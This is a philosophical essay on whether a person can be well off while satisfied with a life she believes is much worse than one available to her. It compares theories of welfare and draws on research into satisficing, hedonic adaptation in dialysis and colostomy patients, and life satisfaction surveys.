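# Satisfaction and objective welfare: whether a life can be good for someone who believes a much better one is available

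## The question and the theories of welfare it divides

Welfare, or well-being, is how good a life is for the person who lives it. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about what welfare consists in, and the disagreement is especially clear in the case of someone who is content with her life but believes that a much better one is available to her. On some theories, her contentment determines how well off she is. On others, she could be content and still be missing most of what would be good for her. The answer also matters outside philosophy. Plant (2025), in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, judges that people's ratings of their own lives are close to becoming a respectable guide to allocating resources, and anyone who compares possible futures for humanity has to decide how much the contentment of their inhabitants should count.

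Ines is content in this way. When asked in a survey, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life, nowadays?", she sincerely answers 9 on a scale from 0 (not at all satisfied) to 10 (completely satisfied). She also believes that a safe and free treatment would give her a far better life. The example doesn't specify what the treatment does, because theories of welfare disagree about what would make her life better. Is Ines's life good? We need to distinguish different senses of "good" before we can answer.

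### Good for whom, and compared with what

A life can be good in ways that do not benefit the person living it. Heathwood, in *Happiness and Well-Being*, imagines a student, Korva, who has come to think that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, and asks the reader to assume that she is right. In one future she keeps eating it, enjoys her meals and her friends, and rarely thinks about the matter again. In the other she gives it up, her meals and health get worse, and her family's teasing leaves her more distant from them. Heathwood expects readers to find the vegetarian life morally better and the meat-eating life better for Korva. A life can also have more meaning or excellence without being better for the person living it, since mastering a difficult skill often requires sacrifice. So if the treatment would make Ines more generous, or a better musician, that alone would not show that it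 was good for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* similarly notes that the serenity of a Vermeer painting is a kind of goodness but is not good *for* the painting.

Welfare also differs from happiness in the everyday sense of being in high spirits. Ines could give her 9 on a gloomy afternoon, because the survey measures her life satisfaction, which is her judgement about her life and not her mood. Researchers measure feelings with other instruments, such as the Day Reconstruction Method, which Plant describes. People divide the previous day into episodes and score each one, which takes about forty minutes, while the satisfaction question takes thirty seconds or less. The theories disagree about whether welfare consists in the feelings, in the judgement or in something else, so nobody can settle the question by definition.

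Calling a life good places it above some standard, while calling it better only ranks it against another life. The lowest standard for a good life is the point at which a life is worth having at all. Someone in terrible and unending agony falls below it, since her life is worse for her than no life, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Ines's life could be good by any sensible standard even if the treated life ranked far above it.

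Finally, the treatment is at most a means. Heathwood distinguishes what is *basically* good for a person, or good in itself, from what is *derivatively* good, or good because of its connection to something else. A visit to the dentist is derivatively good, and it doesn't benefit someone without teeth. To find out whether something is basically good, Heathwood compares two cases that differ only in that thing. Giles lies in a coma and dies two days later. In one version his body is otherwise in perfect health, and in the other he also has a slightly bruised kidney. Heathwood judges that Giles is no worse off with the bruise, and concludes that health is useful but not basically good. Theories of welfare are about basic goods, so in Ines's case they concern what the treated life would have to contain to be better for her.

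### Five accounts of what makes a life go well

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorted theories of welfare into hedonistic, desire-fulfilment and objective list theories. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* describes this division as now standard but argues for a broader classification. Life satisfaction theories are popular among social scientists but are not on Parfit's list, and philosophers who discuss them usually treat them as an addition to it.

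Hedonism is the view that welfare consists only in the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by its intensity and duration. In the simplest version, a life with experiences of intensity *i* (negative for pains) and duration *d* has welfare *i*₁*d*₁ + *i*₂*d*₂ + … + *i*ₙ*d*ₙ. Ines's 9 does not itself count in that sum, but a pleasant feeling of satisfaction does. Parfit doubts that all pleasures share a common feeling, and describes a version of hedonism on which one experience is better than another if the person prefers it for what it is like. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. On Parfit's version, Freud had the better state of mind.

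Desire theory is the view that welfare consists in getting what one wants. This is too broad, and Parfit's text consists largely of revisions to it. Suppose I meet a sick stranger and hope she recovers. She is cured, but I never see her again or learn of it. Her cure does not make my life go better, so Parfit turns to a theory that counts only desires about one's own life. Adding up satisfied desires raises another problem. Suppose an injection gives you an intense craving every morning, and you are also given a lifetime's supply of the drug that ends it. If every satisfied desire adds to the total, the injection has improved your life. Parfit finds that implausible and gives priority to *global* desires, which are about one's life, or a part of it, as a whole. For Ines, this would mean counting her preference between the two lives, not the number of small wants each would satisfy.

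Objective list theory is the view that welfare consists of several goods, some of which count whether or not the person wants them. Parfit's examples include knowledge, rational activity, developing one's abilities and awareness of true beauty. *The Elements of Well-Being* defends a shorter list: pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. It leaves out appreciating beauty and living a morally good life. Because the list includes pleasure, someone who accepts it can agree with the hedonist that Ines's enjoyment is good for her, while disagreeing about whether anything else is.

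Life satisfaction theory is the view that welfare consists in a person's favourable judgement of how her life is going overall. The usual argument for it appeals to authority: if anyone gets to decide what makes Ines's life go well, surely it is Ines. Plant illustrates the appeal with a struggling artist, poor and often rejected, who is miserable and still firmly judges that life as a painter goes better than life as an accountant would. A hedonist must recommend accountancy, while a life satisfaction theorist takes the artist's word. (Plant goes on to reject the theory, and argues that it amounts to a global desire theory under another name.)

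*Subjective theories of well-being* (Heathwood 2014) also lists hybrid theory, the view that a life goes well when the person enjoys or cares about things that are worth enjoying or caring about.

### Where the line between subjective and objective falls

These theories divide over a question like the one Socrates asks about piety in Plato's *Euthyphro*. Do people want friendship and knowledge because these are good to have, or are they good to have because people want them? Subjectivists about welfare hold that things are good for a person only because of her own attitudes to them. Objectivists hold that some things are good for her whatever her attitudes. Heathwood, who leans towards subjectivism, describes Doualy, a student who reads that knowledge is a basic good and dutifully learns a great deal of medieval Japanese history. It bores her and is of no use to her, and she will never be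 glad to have learned it. An objectivist who counts knowledge as a basic good has to say she is better off, if only a little, but a subjectivist does not.

Heathwood calls a theory subjective if it holds that everything basically good for a person either is the object of a favourable attitude of hers or itself involves such an attitude. The second condition covers goods like being happy about one's job, since a person can be happy about her job without ever having formed an attitude to that happiness. A theory is objectivist if it includes even one basic good that meets neither condition.

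Whether hedonism is an objective or a subjective theory depends partly on what pleasure is. If pleasure is a sensation, like the smell of coffee, then having it requires no favourable attitude, and hedonism is objective. If pleasure is a matter of liking what one experiences, hedonism is subjective. *A Hedonic Subjectivism* (2025) takes the second view, arguing that when someone takes pleasure in a thing, that thing is good for her. Plant instead classifies theories by who decides what is good for a person. Pleasure would benefit the struggling artist whatever the artist thought of it, so Plant classes hedonism as objectivist, along with most desire theories.

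Wall and Sobel (2025) argue in *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being* that these choices matter, because rival ways of drawing the line sort the theories differently and change the force of the classic arguments. Their own proposal, the "Revised Euthyphronic View", classifies a theory as subjectivist according to the role it gives *warrantless* attitudes in grounding welfare. These are likings that no merit in the object calls for, such as a taste for one flavour of ice cream over another. The standard test case is John Rawls's imagined man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. A subjectivist can say that the counting is good for him just because he likes it. A hybrid theorist who holds that liking something adds to welfare only if the thing is worthwhile cannot say this, and by Wall and Sobel's test such a theory is objectivist even though it requires enjoyment.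 *Hybrid Goods* (2025), also by Wall and Sobel, examines goods such as friendship whose value comes partly from warrantless favouring and partly from objective features.

For Ines, the test is whether her liking for her present life could make it good for her even if it had little else to recommend it. Heathwood thinks the two camps seldom disagree in practice, since most people enjoy and want the things that objectivists list. That is a fair point about most people, but Ines is a harder case because someone so satisfied may feel little desire for the life she believes to be better.

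### What Ines believes

Suppose Ines expresses her belief by saying, "A much better life is objectively available to me." The word "objectively" is ambiguous. It might mean only that there is a fact about whether a much better life is available to her, so that she could be right or wrong. A hedonist can use the word in that sense too. Or it might mean that the life is better by the standards of an objectivist theory of welfare.

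On the *felt* reading, the treated life would contain a better balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. Ines may never have felt anything like it, and she could easily overestimate or underestimate how good it would feel.

On the *preference* reading, Ines would prefer the treated life if she knew what both lives were like. But preferences can change with the life one leads. Parfit considers a choice between going to a party and staying at home with *King Lear*. If I would be glad of my choice either way, and only my actual gladness counts, then each evening turns out better than the other, which is a contradiction. Parfit therefore compares the strength of the preferences a person would have in each alternative. If I would be mildly glad to have gone to the party and very glad to have stayed in, staying in is better for me. So another life could have been better for someone who was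 glad, all her life, of the one she chose. Ines's gladness is compatible with the preference reading, provided that she would be much gladder after the treatment.

On the *objective* reading, the treated life would be better for her whatever she felt or preferred, perhaps because it would contain deeper understanding or greater achievement.

All three readings could be true of the same treatment. Parfit points out that an objective list theory and an informed preference theory might agree about every case and still be different theories. The objective list theorist would say that people want not to be deceived because deception is bad for them, while the preference theorist would say that deception is bad for them because they do not want it.

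"Available" is ambiguous as well. A treatment that is safe and free is open to Ines now. If it required five years away from her friends, those years would count as part of the treated life, which might then no longer be much better than her present one. If doctors develop the treatment only after her death, the better life will be open to people born later but never was to her. She could reasonably envy them, but her own life would not fall short of anything she could have had.

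That leaves two gaps that are easily confused. The first is between how satisfied Ines is and how well off she is. The second, her *shortfall*, is between how well off she is and how well off she would be in the better life open to her. Suppose we could measure welfare on a scale from 0 to 100, and that Ines is at 85 and would be at 99 after the treatment. Her rating of 9 out of 10 then seems fair for the life she has, but she still has a shortfall of 14. Now suppose a man rates his life 3 out of 10, although he is also at 85 and no better life is open to him. His rating is far too low, but he has no shortfall. So evidence that Ines could have a much better life is not by itself evidence that she misjudges the one she has.

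The theories give different accounts both of what she believes and of how her rating bears on her welfare.

| Theory | What Ines believes about the treated life | How her 9 bears on her welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | It would feel much better to live. | As evidence of how her life feels; any pleasure she takes in her satisfaction also counts |
| Desire theory | She would strongly prefer it if she knew both lives. | As evidence that she has what she wants |
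| Objective list theory | It would contain much more of what is good for her, wanted or not. | As evidence at most, unless satisfaction is itself on the list |
| Life satisfaction theory | Living it, she would judge her life to be going much better. | Directly: the judgement she reports is her welfare |
| Hybrid theory | She would enjoy or care about much more that is worth it. | To the extent that what satisfies her is worth being satisfied with |

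## How a person can be satisfied and still believe another life would be better

We can ask whether Ines's satisfaction is consistent with her belief about the treatment before we ask which is better evidence of how well off she is.

A person can be satisfied with her life and believe another would be better without contradicting herself, just as a tenant can be satisfied with her flat while knowing that the one upstairs is bigger, quieter and the same price. But consistent attitudes can still be unreasonable to hold together. If the upstairs flat is empty, the landlord has offered it to her, and she is still satisfied with her own, her friends may wonder whether she has understood the offer.

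The survey's question also matters, because the top of Ines's scale is complete satisfaction, not the best life she could have. Her 9 therefore does not mean she is nine-tenths of the way to that life. If the survey had asked her to rate her life on a scale from the worst to the best possible for her, a 9 would be hard to reconcile with her belief.

### Judging a life good enough

The philosopher Dan Haybron has argued since 2007 that being satisfied with your life means judging it good *enough*, which you can do without judging it good. Haybron imagines a country called Tiny Timsylvania, after the frail, cheerful boy in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*. Everyone there is disabled and mildly depressed, and they habitually count their blessings. A survey might well find very high life satisfaction. The citizens need not be confused, since they know that their lives are bad, that everyone else's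 are too, and that things could be much worse. Even so, a newspaper report that they were happy would surprise most readers. In another of Haybron's countries, Archie Bunkerton, people enjoy complaining, so their ratings might be low however well they were doing. Haybron still thinks the ratings are useful, because within either country the people whose lives go better by their own standards may also report more satisfaction.

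Haybron sets out the reasoning more fully in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011). Suppose you care about your work, your children and your health, and only your work is going badly. These things have no common unit, so it may be arbitrary whether you rate your life as a whole at 4 or at 7. Even if you settled on a number, your values would not determine how high it had to be for you to be satisfied. One person might reasonably be satisfied with a 2, while another with the same values requires a 9.

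Something other than those values therefore has to set the standard, and Haybron thinks ethical ideals can properly do so. Someone who prizes gratitude may set it low, while someone wary of complacency may set it high. The standard can also vary with the occasion, so you might be very satisfied with your life after a funeral and dissatisfied after a school reunion without being mistaken either time. Haybron also describes a cancer patient who is more satisfied with his life after the diagnosis than before, because gratitude and fortitude now matter more to him than avoiding complacency. He may believe he is worse off than he was, and even that he is doing badly, but he accepts his life and is glad not to have one of the much worse lives he can imagine.

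Someone can be grateful for a small meal and still be hungry, so gratitude for a life does not by itself make the life enough. But Haybron needs only a weaker claim, and it seems right. He needs a person's values to leave open how good a life must be to be enough, and a grateful person who sets a low standard to be making no mistake.

Ines's attitudes are easier to reconcile than the patient's, because she thinks her life is good and another would be better, while he thinks his is going badly. If his attitudes are consistent, so are hers. But the same reasoning makes her 9 less informative, since with a low enough standard she could have given a 9 whether her welfare was 40 or 85.

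A person can also be glad of a life for reasons that have little to do with how good it was for her. In *The Concept of a Good Life*, Haybron (2020) describes Andreas, a guitar maker with a terminal illness who wants to know whether he should be glad of the course his life took. He spent it trying to make instruments as close to perfect as possible. The work exhausted him, strained his family and never paid very well, and he was irritable and anxious for most of his life. He concludes that he would have been better off building merely excellent guitars for a larger firm nearby, but he is still glad of the path he took. He suspects that the two lives are about on a par on the whole, and that he could reasonably have chosen either.

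Haybron explains this by giving "a good life" a wider sense than welfare. In that sense, a good life is one worth wanting overall, counting everything that matters in assessing it, including excellence and beauty. Andreas thinks the other life would have been better for him but not better overall, so he can be glad of his own without misjudging his welfare. Whether the same could be true of Ines depends on the treatment. If she would have to give up something she values apart from her own welfare, as Andreas would have lost his best guitars by working for the firm, she can be glad of her present life for his reason. If the treated life would be better for her and no worse in any other way, she has to rely on the thought that her life is good enough. Unlike Andreas, who can only look back, she still has to decide whether to have the treatment.

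### Which comparison a contented person makes

Cheshire Calhoun's article *On Being Content with Imperfection* (2017) offers a different way to reconcile the two attitudes. For Calhoun, contentment always involves a comparison with how things might have gone. Kauppinen (2019), reviewing Calhoun's book *Doing Valuable Time*, which also discusses contentment, points out that this comparison separates contentment from satisfaction.

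Flynn (2021), in *Morality and Irony*, illustrates the account with a traveller whose flight is cancelled and who must wait hours for an overnight plane. A discontented traveller thinks of how the day could have gone better, dwells on the back pain and lost sleep, feels steadily worse and decides that this is not good enough. A contented traveller thinks of how it could have gone worse, notices what is pleasant about the afternoon and decides that it is fine. Both know the same facts, but they differ in what Calhoun calls an *expectation frame*, a picture of what it would be for things to go well, and in whether they feel entitled to expect that much.

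On this account, Ines can be content because she dwells on how her life is better than many she might have had, even though it is worse than one she could have now. Both comparisons are accurate. The account also suggests that her contentment might not last, because whenever she thinks about the treatment, she makes the kind of comparison that discontented people dwell on.

Calhoun thinks some standards of comparison are less justified than others. Some of these rest on a vice, such as assuming that one deserves special treatment. Others rest on bias, as when people overlook how much depends on luck or compare themselves only with members of a privileged group. Calhoun also thinks people tend towards discontent because planning keeps their attention on problems, while consumer culture and the wish for status keep it on what others have. Calhoun counts a habit of contentment as a virtue because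 it corrects for this tendency. The habit has limits, since people should not accept violations of their rights as good enough.

If Ines were discontented, it would be hard to accuse her of any of these faults, because she would be comparing her life with one she could have next week without making anyone worse off. Calhoun's case against discontent therefore has little force in her situation, but it doesn't follow that she would be wrong to remain content.

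Flynn raises the related objection that Calhoun explains what is often wrong with discontent but not what makes it right when it is, and that a person who looks for the bright side of everything can seem numb to what is at stake. Flynn suggests that the things we value can themselves call for particular attitudes. If your friend achieves something, being glad about it is part of valuing the friendship, but a stranger who reads about it in the paper and feels nothing has done nothing wrong.

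Suppose Ines cares a great deal about playing the cello, and the treatment would cure the stiffness in her hands. If she felt no discontent about leaving it uncured, we might doubt that she cares about the cello as much as she says. Now suppose the treatment would instead give her a deep understanding of a subject that has never interested her. Nothing she values would give her reason to be discontented without it, even if objectivists about welfare are right that the understanding would be good for her. So whether her contentment is reasonable depends partly on whether the better life is better in ways she already cares about.

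### Whether "satisfied" means that life is going well

Plant rejects the life satisfaction theory, chiefly because it implies that a person could raise or lower her own welfare on a whim, but defends it against Haybron. On that theory, being satisfied with your life is judging that it is going well, so a man who was satisfied with his life and thought it was going badly would be making two incompatible judgements. Plant agrees that he could feel satisfied while judging that his life is going badly, but says this is no objection because the theory counts the judgement, not the feeling. Nor does Plant worry that people set different standards for their lives, since the attraction of the theory is that it lets them.

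This dispute depends on what people mean when they call themselves satisfied. Plant takes them to mean that their lives are going well by whatever standard they choose, while Haybron takes them to mean that their lives are good enough to accept. Haybron's reading seems closer to ordinary English. A runner with an injured knee can say that her race went badly and that she is satisfied with it, without seeming to contradict herself. Plant's charge of inconsistency holds only if the life satisfaction theory's account of satisfaction is right, and Haybron's patient is a reason to doubt that account. A defender of the theory could drop the word "satisfied" and count only people's judgements of how well their lives are going. But then a survey that asks people how satisfied they are might not measure what the theory says matters.

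On either view, Ines does not contradict herself, because a life can be going well when another would go much better. If Haybron is right, she could be almost completely satisfied at nearly any level of welfare, so her 9 puts no limit on how much better the treated life could be. If her 9 is instead her estimate of how well her life is going, the scale has only one point left for a *far* better life. She might explain that she was comparing herself with the people she knows, so the treated life would be above the top of the scale, or that the step from 9 to 10 is much bigger than the others. Either explanation is coherent, but each makes the 9 less impressive than it looked.

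### Whether it is rational to decline a better life

Being satisfied with a life doesn't commit anyone to keeping it, just as a tenant can enjoy her flat until the day she moves. In *Rationality within Reason*, Schmidtz (1992) remarks that it makes sense to aim higher as higher goals come within reach. He finds it harder to understand why people then also raise the standard by which they call their present situation satisfactory, which can leave them unable to appreciate how well their lives are going. Ines could avoid this by staying satisfied with her life and still having the treatment. A further question is whether it would be rational for her to refuse the treatment because she has enough.

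Michael Slote argues in *Beyond Optimizing* (1989) that turning down a better option can be rational. He defends *satisficing*, or choosing what is good enough rather than holding out for the best. In an example that Schmidtz discusses, a man selling his house receives a good offer and accepts it immediately, although he could wait a few days for a higher one with nothing to lose. He does so because his wants are modest, not because he fears losing the buyer or dislikes haggling. Slote also describes a woman who wants to be a fine lawyer, like her mother, but has no wish to be the best lawyer she could be. She need not think that more ambition would damage the rest of her life. Slote thinks common sense supports both people, and concludes that rationality does not always require people to choose what is best for themselves, even when nobody else's interests are at stake.

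Schmidtz thinks that this is right about much of daily life, and explains why. Someone looking for a house does not have a ranking of every house, so she needs a rule for when to stop looking. One rule is to stop when further search is no longer worthwhile, which happens when *pg* − *c* falls below zero, where *p* is the chance of finding something better, *g* is how much better it would be and *c* is the cost of looking. A satisficer stops when she finds something good enough, which requires far less information. When choosing between brands of toothpaste, even working out the ideal moment to stop comparing would be a waste of time.

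Stopping a search early also leaves time for other things. Schmidtz distinguishes a *local* optimum, the best outcome in one part of life, from a *global* optimum, the best life as a whole. People who want their lives as a whole to go well will accept a good enough outcome in most parts of them. Change is also a burden in itself. Someone who moved house every month would keep paying for the moves and never enjoy a house. Some goods, such as those of a marriage, come only to people who have stopped looking for something better. If Ines rarely wonders how to improve her life, that may be part of why it is going well.

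This defence of satisficing does not extend to someone who already has both options available. Schmidtz imagines a seller who prefers more money and receives two offers at the same time, one of $200,000 and one of $210,000. The seller can't justify taking the lower offer on the grounds that it is satisfactory, because the higher one is too. Schmidtz holds that a choice is rational only if the person did not recognise clearly better reasons for choosing something else. He suspects that Slote's seller seems sensible because readers know that in real housing markets, someone who turns down a good offer may not get another.

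That reply is convincing about the seller but less convincing about the lawyer. Schmidtz points out that a modest ambition can serve several purposes, such as leaving her time for her children or giving her a concrete target on the way to something higher. But Slote claims that her ambition can make sense even if it serves no such purpose. That claim is hard to test by intuition, because it is hard to imagine her pursuing a greater ambition without giving anything up.

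When the treatment is safe and free, Ines is like the seller with two offers and has no more searching to do. If she is at 85 and would be at 99 after the treatment, then *p* is 1, *g* is 14 and *c* is 0, so *pg* − *c* is 14. Her satisfaction with her present life doesn't justify refusing, since she would be satisfied with the other one too. Nor can she say that refusing serves a wider plan, because the treatment would improve her life as a whole.

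Slote could still say that she is moderate and give no further reason. Schmidtz would want a reason, and she may have one. She might prefer a moderate life for its own sake, although if that preference is strong enough, life with the treatment may not be much better for her. Like Andreas, she might care about something other than her welfare. Schmidtz accepts that there may be no best option when a person's values conflict, and in that case she could reasonably choose either life. Without such a reason, her refusal looks like a mistake or a sign that she doesn't fully believe what she says about the treatment.

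Ines could argue that a person has to stop somewhere. Schmidtz borrows a case from the philosopher John Pollock about an immortal who owns a bottle of wine that improves so quickly that waiting another day is always better. If he always waits, he never drinks it, so it is rational for him to pick some day, even though he cannot justify choosing that day over the next. But this argument depends on an endless series of improvements, whereas Ines has a single offer.

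The case changes if the treatment has drawbacks. If five years away from her friends take 10 points off the treated life, she still gains 4, but if they take off 16, she ends up 2 points worse off and is right to refuse. She may also lose something before the treatment begins, because she has to find out whether the clinic's promises are true. Suppose there is one chance in four that they are, and that months of enquiry would take 4 points off her life. Then *pg* − *c* is 0.25 × 14 − 4, or −0.5, and it makes sense for her not to look into it.

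Not enquiring is sensible here because of the 85, though, not the 9. Consider a citizen of Tiny Timsylvania who also rates his life 9 but is at 30. If he has the same chance of reaching 99 and would lose the same 4 points by enquiring, his expected gain is 0.25 × 69 − 4, or 13.25. He would be making a serious mistake if he decided not to enquire because he was satisfied.

If the treatment is open only to other people, Ines has nothing to decline and no shortfall. She can believe that their lives will be much better than hers and be satisfied with her own. Whether she should also be content depends on why she cannot have the treatment. If it works only in people with a gene that she lacks, she could be discontented only if she expected good luck, and Calhoun thinks that expectation is unreasonable. If the clinic turns her away because of her religion, Calhoun's exception for violated rights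 applies. She can still be satisfied with her life as a whole, but she should not regard the clinic's conduct as good enough.

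## What satisfaction surveys and people's choices show

Ines's attitudes are consistent, but that does not show that anyone has them. The closest real cases come from medicine, where researchers have asked the same people how they feel and what they would give up to live differently.

### What patients would give up to be healthy

Health economists use a question called the *time trade-off* to measure how much people want to be healthy. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) reports how people with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag, answered it. The patients imagined that they had ten years, or 120 months, left to live and said how many of those months they would give up to spend the rest with normal bowel function. The median answer was 18 months. Someone who gives that answer values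 102 months without a colostomy as much as 120 months with one, so a month with a colostomy is worth 102 ÷ 120, or 0.85, of a healthy month.

These patients reported moods similar to those of people without colostomies. Like Ines, they felt fine but thought another life would be much better. Their answers are also about the size we would predict from her numbers. Suppose that 0 on her scale marks a life no better for her than no life, and that welfare adds up over time. Ten years at 85 then contain as much welfare as about 8.6 years at 99, so she should be willing to give up about 17 of her 120 months for the treatment.

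Some patients would give up far more time. Loewenstein and Ubel cite a 1976 study by George Torrance in which many people on dialysis, which filters the blood when the kidneys fail, would have given up over half their remaining years for working kidneys. *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease* reports that 201 people with this bowel disease valued their current health at 0.83 on average, close to the figure for colostomies. Yet 103 of them would not have given up any time. Some may have been well when they answered, and others may object to giving up any of their life for better health. Whatever the reason, the average describes few of the 201, and many people with a chronic illness are not in Ines's position.

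### Whether patients really feel as well as they say

People might claim to be happier than they are when a researcher asks about their lives, or remember the past week as better than it was. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, avoided the memory problem by recording moods as they happened. They gave handheld computers to 49 patients who had dialysis for about three hours, three times a week, and to 49 healthy people of similar age, education, race and sex. For a week, the devices beeped at random moments, and each person reported their mood on a scale from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant).

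The dialysis patients' mood averaged 0.70 and the healthy people's 0.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had a good chance of detecting a gap of 0.23 with samples of this size, so a much larger one is unlikely, but they could have missed a small one. The healthy people badly misjudged life on dialysis, predicting an average mood of −0.38, on the unpleasant side of the scale. Only about a third of the eligible patients agreed to take part, so the study may have left out the most miserable. But many who declined filled in a short questionnaire, and they rated their typical mood at 0.74.

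Adaptation may be less complete for colostomies. Díaz-Sánchez, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Ostomy on Quality of Life in Patients with Colorectal Cancer*, combined six studies and found that patients with a colostomy had a lower quality of life than patients without one, by 0.29 of a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the average patient with a colostomy scores lower than about 61 per cent of patients without one. The difference is small but consistent across the studies. The questionnaires covered physical and social abilities as well as feelings, so some of the gap may reflect lost abilities rather than lower moods.

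### Whether patients misjudge health or value more than mood

People may give up years of life to be rid of an illness that has little effect on their mood because they overestimate how much happier they would be without it. Riis and colleagues asked the dialysis patients what their average mood would be if they had never had kidney disease. They said 1.16, which is 0.46 above their own measured mood. The healthy people's measured mood was only 0.13 above the patients'. Riis and colleagues suggest that the patients may have been imagining the joy of recovering, which fades, instead of the ordinary experience of being well. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* reports a similar error among 44 patients with spinal cord injuries, who expected their ratings of their own health to rise by 0.16 over the course of the study, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratings rose by 0.06.

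The other explanation, which Loewenstein and Ubel favour, is that people care about more than their moods. They might want to be able to travel or eat what they like, even if they have learned to be cheerful without it. To test this, Loewenstein, Ubel and their colleagues asked people to recall good and bad events and consider how quickly their feelings about them had faded. Afterwards, people gave higher estimates of the quality of life of someone with paraplegia or an amputated leg. In another experiment, some people did this exercise before saying how much life they would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to avoid one of four conditions. The exercise made no significant difference to their answers. If people wanted health only for the sake of their moods, learning that their moods would recover should have made them less willing to give up life or risk death for it. But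 the exercise may have been too brief to change their minds by much, and the participants were only imagining the conditions.

In another study by Loewenstein and colleagues, participants compared two patients who both died after thirty days in intensive care. One had less pain, more control, more say over treatment and better support for the family. Participants then shortened that patient's life until the two lives seemed equally good. The median participant took off 8.3 months, although the two lives had differed only in the last month. Loewenstein and Ubel take this as evidence that people do not value a life by adding up its moments. A hedonist could reply that a month of agony may be bad enough to outweigh eight good months. But people also gave up more than seven months for each of the improvements other than pain relief, and the reply is harder to make about those.

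People who have lived both ways can disagree about how much better one is, so asking them may not settle the matter. Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies?*, surveyed 195 current and former colostomy patients, including 100 whose surgeons had since restored normal bowel function, and 567 members of the public. *Systematic review of health state utility values for economic evaluation* (Jeong and Cairns, 2016) lists the results. Current patients valued life with a colostomy at 0.84 of healthy life, former patients at 0.64 and the public at 0.63. At these values, a current patient would give up about 19 months of life to avoid ten years with a colostomy, and a former patient about 43.

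Smith and colleagues think that former patients no longer remember how life with a colostomy felt, and rely instead on a theory of how it must have affected them. So although former patients have lived both with and without a colostomy, their lower figure may not be the better informed one. The match with the public's figure supports this explanation, because experience should have taught former patients something that the public does not know. Current patients are living with a colostomy but have to remember or imagine life without one, and they may also have stopped wanting what they cannot have.

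So each explanation is probably part of the truth. Ines should worry about the first if she believes that the treated life would *feel* much better, because dialysis patients believe something similar and seem to be mostly wrong. If she would prefer the treated life for other reasons, the evidence about moods does not show that she is mistaken. But it is harder to say what she would prefer if she knew both lives, because she cannot live both at once, and colostomy patients' answers depended on whether they were current or former patients.

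### Whether people choose what they expect to satisfy them

Patients may be unusual, so we should also ask whether people in general pursue their own satisfaction. Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Rees-Jones (2012) gave people hypothetical choices and asked which option would be better for their well-being and which they would choose. *Do People Seek To Maximize Their Subjective Well-Being* (Fleurbaey and Schwandt, 2016) reports that the two answers usually agreed, and that people's choices matched the satisfaction they expected more closely than the feelings they expected. Agreement was lower for important life choices, like the one Ines faces. In a later study, Benjamin and colleagues found that medical students' real choices of where to train sometimes differed from what they predicted would be best for their own well-being, often because they were considering a partner.

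Fleurbaey and Schwandt asked people about their whole lives instead of a single choice. They reasoned that if satisfaction is only one of several things you want, you should be able to get more of it by giving up some of the rest, just as you can always spend more on food by spending less on something else. If you can't think of any way to raise your satisfaction, you may already be getting as much as you can. In 2014 they surveyed 2,632 people in the United States, randomly assigning each to one of three measures: a satisfaction question, a question about the best and worst possible life, or a set of questions about recent feelings. They then asked each person whether they could think of changes that would improve their answer.

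Among the 893 people who answered the satisfaction question, 78 per cent thought of at least one change, but only 37 per cent said any would be easy to make. Across the three groups, the changes people could make most often concerned health, such as taking more exercise. Most people who had not made an easy change said they had wanted to but could not until recently, usually for lack of money, time or self-discipline. Only 10.6 per cent of the satisfaction group had held back because other goals mattered more to them.

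Fleurbaey and Schwandt conclude that nearly 90 per cent of people are trying to get as much satisfaction as they can. They acknowledge that this is an upper limit, because someone who can't think of an improvement may lack imagination, or may have stopped looking once life was good enough, as Slote's satisficer does. The changes people named also tended to be modest, so their answers are little evidence of how they would respond to an offer of a far better life.

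The people who held back for the sake of other goals were more satisfied than the rest, averaging 7.45 against 6.75. More than a third of these goals concerned a partner or family, and many others concerned work or money. Fleurbaey and Schwandt suggest that people whose lives are going well find it easier to make sacrifices, though the sacrifices may also bring benefits later. This is good evidence that a satisfied person can knowingly pass up greater satisfaction, but weaker evidence that her welfare does not consist in satisfaction. A woman who gives up some satisfaction to look after her father may be giving up some of her own welfare for his sake.

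### How people read the scales

The question about the best and worst possible life is called the Cantril ladder, after the psychologist Hadley Cantril. Respondents imagine a ladder with steps numbered from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, "the best possible life for you." Gallup uses the question in its World Poll. On a scale like this, Ines's 9 would conflict with her belief about the treatment.

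People answer the two questions in much the same way. Fleurbaey and Schwandt's respondents averaged 6.82 on satisfaction and 6.63 on the ladder, a difference of borderline statistical significance. About a third of the people who gave themselves a 10 on either question could then think of easy changes that would improve their lives. Only a few dozen people gave a 10, and Fleurbaey and Schwandt think the follow-up questions made them notice possibilities they had not considered. If so, a high score on either scale often means that no better life has come to mind. Ines could have given a 9 on the ladder before she heard of the treatment.

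What people believe about their prospects can also change their scores. *Happily Hopeless*, by Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, followed 71 patients whose bowel surgery had left an opening in the abdomen. The opening was permanent for 30 of them and might be reversible for the other 41. Both groups reported similar trouble with symptoms. Over six months, the permanent group's average satisfaction rose from 4.06 to 4.52 on a scale from 1 to 7, while the other group's fell from 4.44 to 3.95. On the ladder, the permanent group rose from 5.57 to 6.89 and the other group fell from 5.80 to 5.29. The declines could have been due to chance, but the difference between the groups was statistically significant on both measures.

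Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues suggest several reasons why hope might interfere with adapting. People may put off coming to terms with a loss that could turn out to be temporary, or keep comparing their lives with the better one they expect. The second reason fits Calhoun's account of discontent and the worry that Ines's contentment might not last. But the sample was small, and by six months surgeons had restored normal function in 13 of the patients with temporary openings. The researchers left out those patients' later scores, so the remaining scores for this group may have come from its unluckier members.

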